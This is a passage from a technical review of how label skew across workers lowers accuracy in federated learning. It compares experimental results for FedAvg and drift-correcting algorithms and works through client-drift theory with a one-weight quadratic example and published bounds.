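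Li and colleagues also found that accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell as they increased the number of workers while keeping the number of rounds at 50. They suggest that each worker then has so few images that its model overfits them. Because a fixed dataset was divided among more workers, the number of workers and the amount of data per worker again changed together.

### Label skew compared with other kinds of skew

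Two of these studies also tested feature skew and quantity skew, and both found that label skew reduced image classifiers' accuracy much more. Jimenez and colleagues measured the following percent accuracies for FedAvg on CIFAR-10 at the lowest and highest level of each kind of skew.

| Kind of skew | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Label skew | 66.1 | 43.2 |
| Feature skew, by adding noise to the images | 66.1 | 65.8 |
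| Feature skew, by sorting images on their features | 66.4 | 66.3 |
| Quantity skew | 65.8 | 66.0 |

The levels of label, feature and quantity skew are not strictly comparable. The highest Hellinger distance was 0.9 for label and feature skew but only 0.17 for quantity skew, and a distance of 0.9 between features need not be as severe as 0.9 between labels.

Noise caused large losses on the two non-image datasets. On Physionet, the strongest noise lowered FedAvg from 58.0% to 29.4%, but central training on the same noisy data reached only 29.0%, so dividing the data among workers did no further harm. On Covtype, FedAvg fell to 50.0% and central training to 68.5%, so some of the loss there comes from federated training.

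Li and colleagues likewise found that quantity skew hardly affects FedAvg, and noted that the server already weights each worker's model by its number of images. The effect of feature skew was closer to that of mild label skew. On CIFAR-10, mild label skew (a Dirichlet partition with a parameter of 0.5) lowered accuracy from 70.4% to 68.2%, while adding different amounts of noise to each worker's images lowered it to 68.9%. Both together lowered it to 66.1%, a loss of 4.3 points, which is slightly more than the sum of the separate losses. Label skew is therefore much worse than feature skew when workers have only a few classes, but not necessarily when every worker has most of them.

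### Giving every worker a few images of each class

If the missing classes cause the loss, giving each worker a few images from those classes should recover much of the accuracy. Zhao and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10. They divided 40,000 training images among ten workers, one class each, and set the other 10,000 aside as a source of shared images.

In the main example, the server held 4,000 shared images, equal to 10% of the workers' combined data, with the same number from every class. It trained a starting model on them, then sent each worker this model and a random half of the shared images. The workers then ran FedAvg, each training on its 2,000 shared images (the "5%" in the paper's summary) and its own 4,000. Accuracy rose from 44% to roughly 73%.

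So few shared images have such a large effect because they move a worker off the steep part of the curve. Sending half of them reduced a worker's own class from 100% of its data to 70%, and its label distance from 1.8 to 1.2, where the curve is flatter and accuracy is around 77%. Sending the other half lowered the distance only to 0.9 and changed accuracy by less than one point, because the curve is nearly flat in that range.

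The results are a few points below the curve. Without the starting model, sharing all 4,000 images gave 74.1%, whereas the curve is at about 79% for a distance of 0.9. One likely reason is that these runs lasted 300 rounds instead of 500. They also had fewer distinct training images.

Sharing data reduces skew and also gives the workers new images. The server's starting model, trained only on the 4,000 shared images, had already reached about 60% accuracy, so about half of the 30-point gain was available without the workers' data. The one-class partition was so damaging that FedAvg, using 40,000 images split across ten workers, was less accurate than this starting model.

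## How large is the loss on data that is skewed by nature?

Partitioning data by geography lowers an image classifier's accuracy by a few percentage points, much less than exclusive partitions do. The best evidence comes from Flickr-Mammal, a dataset that Hsieh and colleagues built from Flickr photographs. They searched for 48 kinds of mammal and used an image classifier to remove irrelevant results, such as cars in a search for "jaguar". They dropped seven kinds that had no suitable counterpart among the classifier's categories, which left 736,005 photographs in 41 classes.

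Location tags show which continent each photograph comes from. Oceania supplied 6% of all the photographs but more than 70% of the kangaroo photographs. When the counts are adjusted as if every continent had supplied the same number of photographs, Oceania has 92% of the kangaroos and Africa has 72% of the zebras. An even mix would give each continent 20%.

Hsieh and colleagues trained GoogLeNet with one worker per continent, then with one for each of 13 subcontinents. They used the same threshold for Gaia and the same number of local steps for FedAvg as on CIFAR-10. The table gives the accuracy losses in percentage points, relative to full synchronization on IID data, with the CIFAR-10 results for comparison.

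| Partition | Workers | Gaia | FedAvg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr-Mammal, by continent | 5 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Flickr-Mammal, by subcontinent | 13 | 5.2 | 5.5 |
| CIFAR-10, exclusive classes | 5 | 11.1 | 15.1 |

The losses are smaller on Flickr-Mammal partly because most continents have at least some photographs of every mammal. Zhao and colleagues' experiments showed that even a few images of the other classes can help considerably. Subcontinents are more specialized, with most mammals appearing mainly in three to five of the 13. On average, five subcontinents each have less than 1% of a given mammal's photographs. Hsieh and colleagues conclude that a larger number of workers can make the problem worse, but the finer division also increased the skew, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more workers from the effect of more skew.

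Label skew may cause only part of the loss. The Americas and Europe supplied far more photographs than the other continents, and a kangaroo in a European zoo may look different from one in the Australian bush. Distributing the photographs at random removes these differences along with the label skew. However, Hsieh and colleagues expect larger losses with settings that save more communication.

### Photographs divided by user

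Dividing photographs by the person who took them gives many more workers, each with far fewer images. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2020) built two such datasets in *Federated Visual Classification with Real-World Data Distribution*. One has 120,300 photographs of 1,203 plant and animal species, taken by 9,275 users of the nature app iNaturalist. The other has 164,172 photographs of 2,028 landmarks by 1,262 contributors to Wikipedia's image collection.

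Training started from a network pretrained on ImageNet and ran for 5,000 rounds. The table gives accuracy in percent. With server momentum, the server moves the model along a running average of past updates instead of only the latest one.

| Method | Users per round | iNaturalist | Landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 10 | 43.9 | 49.7 |
| FedAvg | 100 | 51.4 | 53.4 |
| FedAvg with server momentum | 10 | 49.1 | 53.7 |
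| FedAvg with server momentum | 100 | 57.2 | 65.0 |
| Central training | – | 57.9 | 67.1 |

All the federated iNaturalist runs in the table also corrected for unequal amounts of data. Each chosen user trained on 256 images per round, repeating some if necessary, and users with more images were more likely to be chosen. On landmarks, giving more weight to classes that were rarer in a user's data than overall raised the best result to 65.9%.

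The best results are therefore only 0.7 and 1.2 points below central training, while plain FedAvg with 10 users per round is 14.0 and 17.4 points below. No run used the same users with randomly assigned images, so these gaps also include the effects of small samples of users and slow training. But the small gaps show that naturally skewed data need not reduce accuracy much if many users take part in each round and the server uses momentum.

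The label distances in these datasets are not comparable with those on CIFAR-10. They average 1.83 for iNaturalist and 1.94 for landmarks, close to the maximum of 2, whereas accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls steeply well before that point. But the average iNaturalist user has 13 photographs, which can cover at most 13 of the 1,203 equally common species. Even if each showed a different species, the label distance would be 2 × (1 − 13/1,203), or 1.98. A user given 13 photographs at random would therefore be just as far from the overall mix. (The reported average is lower because it gives more weight to users with many images.) With many classes and few images per worker, a large label distance may mostly reflect how little data each worker has.

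The landmark dataset also excludes the most extreme skew by design. Hsu and colleagues kept only landmarks that at least ten users had photographed, so no landmark is exclusive to one worker. They also kept only users with at least 30 images of five or more landmarks.

### Aerial photographs and handwriting

*The Impact of Federated Learning on Distributed Remote Sensing Archives*, published in 2026 from work completed in 2021, found that skew had little effect under FedAvg. The study was motivated by geographic skew, such as a country without deserts having no images of them, but its partitions were artificial. The dataset has only 2,100 aerial photographs, and most carry several labels, such as "pavement" and a rarer one.

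Several features of this experiment could have kept the loss small. In the runs with the strongest skew, each worker received up to 80% of the images with one uncommon label, and each of these labels appears in only about 5% of the images. With eight workers, the researchers therefore sorted roughly a third of the dataset by label and spread the rest evenly, so the skew was much milder than if they had sorted 80% of it. The sorted images also carried common labels, which every worker continued to see. Finally, the F1 score was an average over images, so errors on a rare label would hardly have changed it. The result is weak evidence that training on real satellite archives, divided by country, would lose as little accuracy.

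Handwriting data can be partitioned naturally by writer, with one worker for each. FEMNIST divides the handwritten letters and digits it takes from EMNIST this way. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* compares published results on the two datasets. The median accuracy is 80.94% on FEMNIST and 88.84% on EMNIST, a gap of 7.9 points.

The medians combine papers with different networks, algorithms and numbers of rounds, so the gap between them does not measure accuracy loss. Some of the FEMNIST results also come from training under attack, and some versions of EMNIST have fewer classes. One method, pFedGate, was trained for the same number of rounds on both datasets and showed almost no gap, reaching 87.1% to 87.3% on EMNIST and 86.3% to 87.3% on FEMNIST. However, pFedGate fits a personalized model to each worker, which may hide a loss that would appear with a single global model.

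Even a reliable gap would not show how much of the loss comes from label skew. Writers differ in how often they write each character, which is label skew, and in how they form it, which is feature skew. The review cites the same difference between FEMNIST and EMNIST as evidence of both effects. An experimenter could separate them by keeping each worker's number of examples of each character but drawing the examples from random writers. This would preserve the label skew and remove the differences in style.

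### Do standard experiments overstate the loss?

Standard experiments may overstate the harm of label skew, since the losses on some natural partitions are small. Hsieh and colleagues tuned their training settings on IID data only, which may have inflated the losses they measured on skewed data. But the losses persisted when they varied how often workers communicate. With 5 local steps instead of 20, and no two workers sharing a CIFAR-10 class, FedAvg still lost 10.9 points with AlexNet, 6.9 with GoogLeNet and 12.4 with LeNet, compared with FedAvg on IID data.

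These runs did not test other learning rates, but Hsu and colleagues did in a 2020 study. For each level of skew on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes), they searched a grid of learning rates and momentum values and reported the best result. Accuracy still dropped substantially at label distances between about 1.7 and 2.0. Better tuning can therefore reduce the accuracy loss but does not eliminate it under extreme skew.

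Stopping training after a fixed number of rounds is a more serious problem. Skewed data slows training, but Jimenez and colleagues stopped FedAvg after 40 rounds and Li and colleagues after 50. On iNaturalist, the accuracy of FedAvg with 10 users per round rose from 43.9% after 5,000 rounds to 52.8% after 12,500. Stopping early therefore accounted for nearly two thirds of its gap to central training at 5,000 rounds.

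However, more training rounds do not always close the gap. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* cites DSpodFL, a method that reached 80% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST after 3,500 rounds with IID data but only 70% after 15,000 rounds with skewed data. Hsieh and colleagues' CIFAR-10 runs had also stopped improving before they ended. Even where more training would eventually recover the accuracy, the extra rounds take time, particularly on phones with slow connections.

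Standard experiments also divide classes more sharply than most real collections do. The Flickr-Mammal results show this for ordinary photographs, and Hsieh and colleagues say that putting each class at only one worker could be an extreme case for image classification. But this kind of split is normal in face recognition, where all the photographs of one person may be at a single worker.

Artificial partitions can also make training look too easy. According to *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence*, Dirichlet partitions with a fixed alpha often give faster and smoother training than real deployments, because they mainly change the class shares, while real workers also differ greatly in size and may drop out. The review recommends natural partitions as the main test, with Dirichlet partitions as a controlled supplement. The advice is sensible for predicting performance in use, but following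 it would make the effect of label skew harder to isolate.

### One model for everyone or one for each worker?

Label skew can look much less harmful when the goal is to serve each worker's own data instead of training one global model. *Rethinking Data Heterogeneity in Federated Learning* (Morafah, Vahidian and colleagues, 2022) argues that heterogeneity in the usual experiments is not necessarily a problem and can even help. In its CIFAR-10 experiment, FedAvg reached 88.2% on an IID partition and 83.6% with two classes per worker, a loss of about 4.5 points.

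These figures average the workers' accuracies on their own test data, so they don't measure how well one model recognizes all ten classes. A worker with only two classes has an easier task, since guessing between them gives 50% accuracy. In the same study, workers trained alone as a control also averaged 83.6%. The high score therefore reflects how easy two-class problems are, and is little evidence of whether joint training copes with skew.

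Workers with skewed data do not always gain from joint training. On CIFAR-10 with two classes per worker, FedAvg followed by fine-tuning on each worker's data reached 83.5% accuracy, no better than training alone. Under the corresponding partitions, the same method beat training alone by 11.3 points on CIFAR-100 and by 7.5 points on STL-10, a smaller set of labelled photographs. Workers in those two cases probably have too few images per class to train a good model alone.

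Some methods fall between one model for everyone and a separate model for each worker. Hsieh and colleagues suggest training a global model that workers can quickly adapt with a little local data, or training one model for each group of similar workers. In Morafah and colleagues' experiments, a grouping method called IFCA reached 86.6% accuracy on the two-class CIFAR-10 partition, 3.0 points higher than when each worker trained alone.

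Personalization is a reasonable goal for a camera that will always photograph the same animals. The loss in global accuracy remains the relevant measure for workers that need a global model because they are new or may receive data from unfamiliar classes.

### Are class labels the right measure?

Morafah and colleagues also object to the use of labels to measure heterogeneity. They propose comparing the images themselves. For each class, they arrange the images as columns of a matrix and use singular value decomposition to find a few directions that capture most of the variation. These directions span a subspace, and the smallest principal angle between two subspaces U and W measures how similar the classes look:

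Θ₁ = min arccos( |uᵀw| / (‖u‖ ‖w‖) ), over nonzero u in U and w in W

An angle of 0° means the subspaces share a direction, and 90° means they are orthogonal. On CIFAR-10, this measure separates the six animal classes from the four vehicle classes. Morafah and colleagues therefore built a partition in which each worker's two classes come from the same group. FedAvg's accuracy fell to 75.5%, compared with 83.6% when the two classes were chosen regardless of group. They take this as evidence that the usual partition is only mildly heterogeneous and that theirs is a harder test.

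The paper's control experiment suggests a simpler explanation for the drop in accuracy. When workers trained alone, average accuracy fell by almost the same amount, from 83.6% to 75.7%. Differences between workers can't affect a worker that never communicates. The new partition gives workers harder local tasks, because a cat is harder to tell from a dog than from a truck.

A smaller experiment with two workers supports this position better. A worker with ships and trucks scored 83.2% alone, 83.4% when it trained with a worker that had planes and cars, and 81.6% with one that had cats and dogs. A partner with no classes in common can therefore be harmless if its images look similar. But the differences are small, and the test again covered only the first worker's two classes.

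The principal angle measures how similar images look, whereas label skew concerns how classes are distributed among workers. CIFAR-10 is only 6° from SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, although the two share no classes. SVHN is 65° from USPS, a set of handwritten digits, although both contain the digits 0 to 9. The angle may be more useful for finding workers with similar images. *Efficient Distribution Similarity Identification in Clustered Federated Learning* (2022) uses it to group workers without sharing their data, and *FedDAG* (2026), another grouping method, also draws on it.

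Labels are a poor measure of how much workers' data differ when the task does not depend on those labels. Borazjani, Abdisarabshali and colleagues (2025), in *Redefining non-IID Data in Federated Learning for Computer Vision Tasks*, divided photographs of rooms among 25 workers and trained models for seven tasks, including depth estimation, edge detection and scene classification. Skewing the room types ("kitchen", "living room") hardly affected any task except scene classification. For example, the depths in a photograph of a living room may be closer to those in a hallway than to those in another living room.

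They then built a separate partition for each task. A network trained for the task converted each photograph into an embedding, a list of numbers representing the features relevant to that task. A clustering algorithm sorted the embeddings into 16 groups, and a Dirichlet distribution divided each group among the workers as if it were a class. With these partitions, going from the weakest to the strongest skew raised the final training objective on held-out images by 71% for scene classification and by 5% to 19% for the other six tasks. The percentages are not strictly comparable because the tasks use different error measures. Training also lasted only 20 rounds.

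For scene classification, partitioning by label and by embedding gave similar results because photographs of the same room type mostly fell into the same group. The results of Borazjani and colleagues therefore support using label skew for image classifiers, but they also show that it can miss the relevant differences in depth estimation or edge detection.

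## Why does averaging separately trained models lower accuracy?

Between synchronizations, a FedAvg worker trains only on its own images, so its weights move toward values that suit its own classes. Researchers call this client drift. When the workers' movements don't cancel out, the averaged model settles away from the weights that minimize the overall loss. The same can happen without a server, since workers still train alone between exchanges. Client drift explains why FedAvg does worse on skewed data as workers take more local steps. It is less useful for predicting how much accuracy falls, and algorithms built to correct drift have had mixed results.

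### An example with one weight

Suppose that a model has a single weight w, and that two workers with equal amounts of data have these losses:

F₁(w) = 0.5w² and F₂(w) = 4.5(w − 1)²

Worker 1's loss is lowest at w = 0 and worker 2's at w = 1. Their gradients, w and 9(w − 1), cancel at the joint optimum, w = 0.9. This is closer to worker 2's optimum because worker 2's loss curves nine times as sharply, so moving the same distance from its optimum raises its loss more.

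At a learning rate of 0.1, each local step cuts worker 1's distance to its own optimum by 10% and worker 2's by 90%. If both start at 0.9, one step takes them to 0.81 and 0.99, and the average is still 0.9. A second step before averaging takes worker 1 to 0.729, but worker 2 is already close to its optimum and moves only to 0.999, so the average drops to 0.864.

Each round starts from the last average, so the error builds up until a round returns the value it started from. Ten local steps leave worker 1 with 0.9¹⁰ = 0.349 of its distance and worker 2 with almost none, so the resting point satisfies

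w = (0.349w + 1)/2, which gives w ≈ 0.61

| Local steps per round | Resting point |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.61 |
| Unlimited | 0.50 |

With unlimited steps, each worker reaches its own optimum, so the server averages 0 and 1. The average loss is 0.225 at the joint optimum and about 0.44 at 0.61.

Ten local steps do make training faster. Each round leaves 17% of the distance to the resting point, compared with 50% when the workers average after every step. Wang (2026), in *Faster to the Wrong Answer*, derives the largest bias that can accompany a given gain of this kind when all losses are quadratic:

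largest bias = ζ (h_max − χ h_min) / (2 h_min h_max √χ)

Here h_min and h_max are the lowest and highest curvature, and ζ is the typical size of the workers' gradients at the joint optimum. In each round, a worker covers a larger share of the distance to its optimum where curvature is high than where it is low, and χ is the ratio of the larger share to the smaller. In the example, ζ is 0.9 and χ is 1/0.651 = 1.54, so the bias can't exceed 0.30. The actual bias is 0.29, so this example is nearly a worst case.

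### Different optima are not enough

If the losses were 4.5w² and 4.5(w − 1)², both workers would move the same fraction of the way to their own optima. The average would settle at the joint optimum, 0.5, however many local steps they took. For quadratic losses, bias therefore requires differences in curvature as well as in optima.

Mangold, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Refined Analysis of Federated Averaging's Bias and Federated Richardson-Romberg Extrapolation*, derive an approximation that shows both conditions. For a single weight and T local steps, it is

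bias ≈ η(T − 1)/2 × average over workers of (h_k − h) g_k / h

where h_k and g_k are the curvature and gradient of worker k's loss at the joint optimum, and h is the average curvature. The bias disappears if T = 1 or if all the curvatures are equal. The approximation works best when η times T is small. With a learning rate of 0.01 and ten local steps, it puts the example's bias at −0.032, and the exact value is −0.035.

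Neural networks don't have quadratic losses, so equal curvature does less to prevent bias in their average. *What's in a Smoothness Constant?* (Patel, Stich and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample in which two losses have the same curvature at every point, but that curvature doubles as the weight crosses zero. The workers drift to opposite sides of zero and so train under different curvatures, which biases their average.

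Under label skew, a worker's gradients and curvatures differ from the overall average as its class shares do. Mangold and colleagues' formula multiplies these two differences, so doubling the skew should roughly quadruple the bias. This fits the flat start of the accuracy curve that Zhao and colleagues measured, although their losses grew faster, with accuracy loss on CIFAR-10 rising from 0.8 to 7.2 points when the label distance doubled from 0.72 to 1.44. The comparison is rough because accuracy need not fall in proportion to the bias.

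### A bound based on label distance

Zhao and colleagues relate drift to label distance directly. They compare the FedAvg model after m rounds, w_F(m), with a model w_C(m) that has taken the same number of steps on the pooled data. They prove that

‖w_F(m) − w_C(m)‖ ≤ Σ_k (n_k/n) a_k^T ‖w_F(m−1) − w_C(m−1)‖ + η Σ_k (n_k/n) d_k Σ_j a_k^j g_j

where j runs from 1 to T − 1. The first part carries over the gap from the previous round, and the rest is the gap that the current round can add. The terms are:

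- d_k is the label distance of worker k. If every worker has the overall mix of classes, the round adds nothing.
- η is the learning rate, which scales every step.
- T is the number of local steps. With T = 1, the sum over j is empty, so skew adds nothing, as under full synchronization.
- g_j is the size of the largest gradient that any single class produces at a point on the central model's path.
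- a_k equals 1 + η Σ p_k(i) λ_i, where λ_i limits how fast the gradient for class i changes as the weights move. Because a_k is greater than 1, gaps can grow from step to step.

The two models may be much closer than the upper bound allows. The bound is loose partly because the proof adds up the sizes of the workers' deviations and ignores any cancellation between opposite directions. It also grows exponentially with the number of local steps, T. If λ were 1 for every class and the learning rate were 0.1, going from 50 to 250 local steps would multiply the amount a round can add to the bound by more than 100 million. When Zhao and colleagues increased the number of local steps from 50 to 250 in an experiment, accuracy hardly changed.

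A gap between weights also doesn't have to mean a gap in accuracy, because models with very different weights can classify equally well. The part of the bound due to skew is proportional to label distance, so it doesn't predict the steep fall in accuracy near the maximum label distance. Between label distances of 1.62 and 1.8, that part grows by 11%, all else being equal, while accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls by 25 percentage points.

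### How far do the models move?

Zhao and colleagues also measured the gap by training FedAvg and central SGD from identical weights for one round, then dividing the distance between the two resulting sets of weights by the norm of the SGD weights. This weight divergence increased with label distance in every layer on all three of their datasets, most strongly in the first convolutional layer and in the last layer, which produces the class scores. Skew lowered accuracy far more on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, and the maximum divergence was also much larger on CIFAR-10. But the maximum divergence was also larger on CIFAR-10 than on the spoken keywords, where accuracy fell just as severely. Divergence after one round is therefore a poor predictor of how much accuracy is finally lost on different datasets.

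Hsieh and colleagues measured how much workers changed AlexNet's weights between synchronizations. Over the first 25 epochs on CIFAR-10, the average change was 48.5% of the weight's value on the exclusive partition and 20.2% on IID data. They attribute FedAvg's accuracy loss to this larger change. The measurement confirms that workers with two classes move much further, but it covers only the size of each worker's movement. In the quadratic example with equal curvatures, workers also move far in opposite directions, and their average is still correct.

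### Does more local training make it worse?

If drift causes the drop in accuracy, taking more local steps should lower accuracy on skewed data but not on IID data. Hsieh and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with five workers, with each class held by only one worker. One pass through a worker's data takes 500 steps. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Local steps | AlexNet, IID | AlexNet, exclusive | GoogLeNet, exclusive | LeNet, exclusive |
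|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full synchronization | 74.9 | 75.0 | 78.9 | 76.6 |
| 5 | 73.7 | 62.8 | 68.9 | 67.3 |
| 10 | 73.5 | 60.1 | 64.8 | 63.2 |
| 20 | 73.4 | 59.4 | 64.0 | 10.1 |
| 50 | 73.5 | 56.3 | 59.6 | 55.6 |
| 200 | 73.7 | 53.2 | 52.9 | 54.2 |
| 500 | 73.0 | 24.0 | 20.8 | 19.4 |
| 1,000 | 73.4 | 23.9 | 20.9 | 19.0 |

Apart from LeNet's failed run at 20 steps, accuracy on the exclusive partition falls almost steadily as workers take more local steps between synchronizations, while AlexNet's accuracy on IID data stays within 0.7 points. This is the best evidence that local training on skewed data causes the loss. Total training was the same in every run, so workers that took 1,000 local steps at a time synchronized only 64 times. The IID runs did well with equally few synchronizations, but skewed training may need more.

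With only five local steps between averaging rounds, AlexNet's accuracy is 12 points lower than with full synchronization on the same partition, and it falls another 29 points when the number of steps rises from 200 to 500. Momentum may explain part of the loss at five steps. In Hsieh and colleagues' version of FedAvg, each worker keeps its own running sum of past updates when it receives the averaged model, so its next updates are already biased toward its own classes.

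Two other studies appear to disagree, but converting passes over the local data to steps removes most of the conflict. Zhao and colleagues found almost the same accuracy on CIFAR-10 with one local pass per round as with five when each worker held one class. Hsu and colleagues report that synchronizing after one pass instead of five didn't always improve accuracy on skewed data.

| Study | Images per worker | Minibatch | Local steps compared |
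|---|---|---|---|
| Hsieh and colleagues | 10,000 | 20 | 5 to 1,000 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 5,000 | 100 | 50 and 250 |
| Hsu and colleagues | 500 | 64 | about 8 and 40 |

Zhao and colleagues' comparison falls mostly in a range where Hsieh and colleagues also saw modest changes. In Hsieh and colleagues' tests, AlexNet lost 3.1 points between 50 and 200 steps, GoogLeNet 6.7 and LeNet 1.4. But the steps are not equivalent, because Zhao and colleagues used a much higher learning rate (0.1, compared with 0.0002 for AlexNet and 0.002 for the other two networks). Their workers may have come so close to their own optima within one pass that four more passes made little difference, much as the quadratic example levels off at 0.5.

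Another result from Zhao and colleagues does show harm from extra steps. Cutting the minibatch from 100 images to 10, at the same learning rate, gave each worker 500 steps per pass over its data instead of 50. Accuracy fell by 11 points with one class per worker, but rose slightly with two classes per worker and by about two points on IID data. Smaller minibatches also make gradients noisier, so the extra steps may not be the only cause of the drop.

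Hsu and colleagues addressed a different question. They fixed the number of rounds, so workers that made five passes trained on five times as many images in total as workers that made one. They also chose the best learning rate for each setting, and a lower rate can offset the drift from extra steps. Their result means that the benefit of additional training can outweigh the harm from some drift, especially at only 8 or 40 steps per round.

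Li and colleagues found the same trade-off with many more steps. They also fixed the number of rounds, and tested 10, 20, 40 and 80 local passes on CIFAR-10, or about 780 to 6,250 steps for a worker with 5,000 images. FedAvg did best with 20 passes when workers each had one or two classes, and with 10 when the skew was milder. With two classes per worker, 80 passes reduced accuracy considerably.

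### Do corrections for drift recover the accuracy?

Li and colleagues' NIID-Bench tests three algorithms that modify FedAvg. If drift is the main cause of the accuracy loss, the algorithms that reduce drift should help most on strongly skewed data.

FedProx adds a penalty for moving away from the shared model w_t, so each local step becomes

w ← w − η(∇ℓ(w; b) + μ(w − w_t))

where μ sets the strength of the penalty. In the quadratic example, if each worker fully minimizes its penalized loss, the average settles at 0.64 for μ = 1 and at 0.83 for μ = 9. The bias shrinks but never reaches zero, and a stronger penalty slows training. Wang proves that for quadratic losses, FedProx has the same worst-case trade-off between bias and conditioning, which governs speed, as plain local training with a suitable learning rate and number of steps.

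SCAFFOLD corrects the direction of each step instead. Each worker keeps an estimate c_k of its own gradient, the server keeps an average c of these estimates, and the local step is

w ← w − η(∇ℓ(w; b) − c_k + c)

After each round, the worker updates c_k, using either the gradient of its data at the shared model or the average gradient over its local steps. At w = 0.9 in the example, the correct estimates are 0.9 and −0.9, which average 0. Subtracting each worker's estimate from its gradient leaves zero, so both workers now stay at the joint optimum however many local steps they take.

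FedNova deals with workers that take unequal numbers of steps, for example because some have more data. If worker k changes the model by Δ_k = w_t − w^k in τ_k steps, the server applies

w_{t+1} = w_t − τ̄ Σ (n_k/n) Δ_k/τ_k

where τ̄ is the weighted average number of steps. Workers with more steps then no longer dominate the average. When all workers take the same number, FedNova is identical to FedAvg, so it would also settle at 0.61 in the example.

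The table shows percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an IID partition and with mild label skew (a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5). The accuracy loss is relative to the same algorithm on IID data.

| Algorithm | IID | Mild label skew | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 70.4 | 68.2 | 2.2 |
| FedProx | 70.2 | 67.9 | 2.3 |
| SCAFFOLD | 71.5 | 69.8 | 1.7 |
| FedNova | 69.5 | 66.8 | 2.7 |

SCAFFOLD is 1.6 points more accurate than FedAvg on the skewed partition and 1.1 points more accurate on IID data, where there is no label skew to correct. Only about half a point of its advantage is therefore specific to skew.

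Stronger skew leaves more lost accuracy for the corrections to recover, but their results are inconsistent. FedProx clearly beat the other three algorithms when each worker had one class. But FedProx's best penalty was always small, and in many tested settings it trained almost exactly like FedAvg. On CIFAR-10 with one class per worker, SCAFFOLD and FedNova did not improve at all during training. On SVHN, the house-number dataset, SCAFFOLD was much less accurate than the alternatives with one or two classes per worker.

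SCAFFOLD also did badly in every setting where 10 of 100 workers trained per round. On average, a worker updates its estimate only once in ten rounds, and the model has changed by the next time it trains. SCAFFOLD also doubles communication, since workers exchange the estimates as well as the model.

SCAFFOLD's failure with one class per worker is a problem for the view that drift causes most of the accuracy loss. In theory, SCAFFOLD completely removes the bias that causes drift, and it should help most when the skew is extreme. It may fail because a gradient estimate is of little use after hundreds of local steps in a network whose gradients change quickly. Much of the accuracy loss may also have a different source, such as the bias that a worker's output layer develops against classes it never sees. The NIID-Bench results can't distinguish between these explanations.

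### Why does server momentum help so much?

The largest gain comes from a change that leaves the local steps as they are. In the method from Hsu and colleagues, the server adds each round's average change, Δw = Σ (n_k/n) Δ_k, to a running sum v:

v ← βv + Δw, then w ← w − v

With server momentum of β = 0.9, the effect of a round fades over roughly the next ten rounds. In the most skewed setting, momentum raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 30.1% to 76.9%. When five of 100 workers trained in each round, each making one pass over its local data, accuracy stayed above 75% at every level of skew.

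Momentum does not remove the bias in the quadratic example. The model stops changing only when v is zero, which requires the average change to be zero, and with ten local steps this still happens at 0.61. Momentum probably helps mainly by combining updates from several rounds. Five workers with one class each can't cover all ten classes in one round, but ten successive groups of five cover nearly all of them. FedAvg's large accuracy losses with few workers per round may therefore come as much from missing classes as from drift.

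Less drift may still explain some of the improvement. Hsu and colleagues tuned the learning rate and momentum (β) together, and with few workers per round they needed high momentum and a low local learning rate. A low learning rate keeps workers closer to the shared model during local training, and momentum makes up for the smaller steps.

### Are the bounds on drift too pessimistic?

Many analyses of FedAvg assume that gradient dissimilarity, the average squared difference between a worker's gradient and the overall gradient, stays below a fixed limit at every possible set of weights. Patel and colleagues point out that for quadratic losses, this assumption holds only if all workers have the same curvature. The assumption therefore rules out the example above, in which the two gradients differ by 9 − 8w and grow further apart as w moves away from 9/8. The only quadratic losses it allows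 are those for which averaging causes no bias.

Wang, Das and colleagues (2022), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Federated Averaging with Heterogeneous Data*, argue that such analyses also exaggerate the harm because they ignore cancellation, where individual workers may move far while their average hardly changes. They propose measuring the average drift at the optimum. All workers start from the best shared weights and take their local steps, then the size of their average movement is divided by the learning rate and the number of steps.

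The average drift was close to zero on FEMNIST, the handwriting dataset with one worker per writer, and on a next-word prediction task with text from Stack Overflow. It stayed close to zero as the number of local steps increased, although the individual movements grew. At two points during FedAvg training on FEMNIST, the bound that ignores cancellation was about ten times as large as the actual average bias.

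They also prove that cancellation can be nearly complete in linear regression when workers have different inputs but the same relationship between inputs and outputs, with random noise. The workers' errors are then independent, so the average drift shrinks as one over the square root of the number of workers.

That result gives little reason to expect averaging to work on exclusive partitions. Five workers are too few for random differences to cancel out much, and these workers differ because of the classes they hold, not because of noise. Wang and colleagues accept that the older theory matches results on artificially partitioned data, citing Hsu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments. With one class per worker, the average drift from good weights is clearly not negligible, since Zhao and colleagues' pretrained network was about 20 points less accurate with FedAvg than with pooled SGD.

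Patel and colleagues replace the limit on gradient differences with one on curvature differences, τ, and prove error bounds for convex losses. Without gradient noise, and ignoring constant factors, the overall loss after R rounds of T local steps exceeds its minimum by at most

L S²/(T R) + (L τ²)^(1/3) S²/R^(2/3) + (L ζ² S⁴)^(1/3)/R^(2/3)

Here L is the highest curvature, S is an upper bound on the distance from the starting weights to the optimum, and ζ is the typical size of the workers' gradients at the optimum. If workers instead use all T gradient computations for a single synchronized step per round, the error is about L S²/R. Extra local steps reduce only the first of the three terms, so they are worthwhile when the workers' curvatures and gradients at the optimum are similar enough.

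An advantage is guaranteed only if τ is below roughly L/√R, which over 10,000 rounds is about 1% of the highest curvature, L. Workers with entirely different classes would meet this condition only if the losses for those classes happened to have almost the same curvature.

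## What happens to the classes a worker has never seen?

When a worker has no images of a class, the standard training loss lowers that class's score at every local step, so by the end of a round the worker's model may almost never predict it. Averaging the model with those of workers that have the class restores only part of the lost accuracy. This is a form of client drift in which the worker's class proportions determine the direction of the drift.

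### How one training step changes the scores

The last layer of the network, the output layer, receives a list of features h from the layers below. It computes a score s_c = w_c·h + b_c for each class c, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities p_c = exp(s_c) / Σ exp(s_j). The usual loss for an image of class y is cross-entropy:

ℓ = −log p_y = −s_y + log Σ exp(s_j)

Its derivative with respect to the score of class c is

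∂ℓ/∂s_c = p_c − t_c

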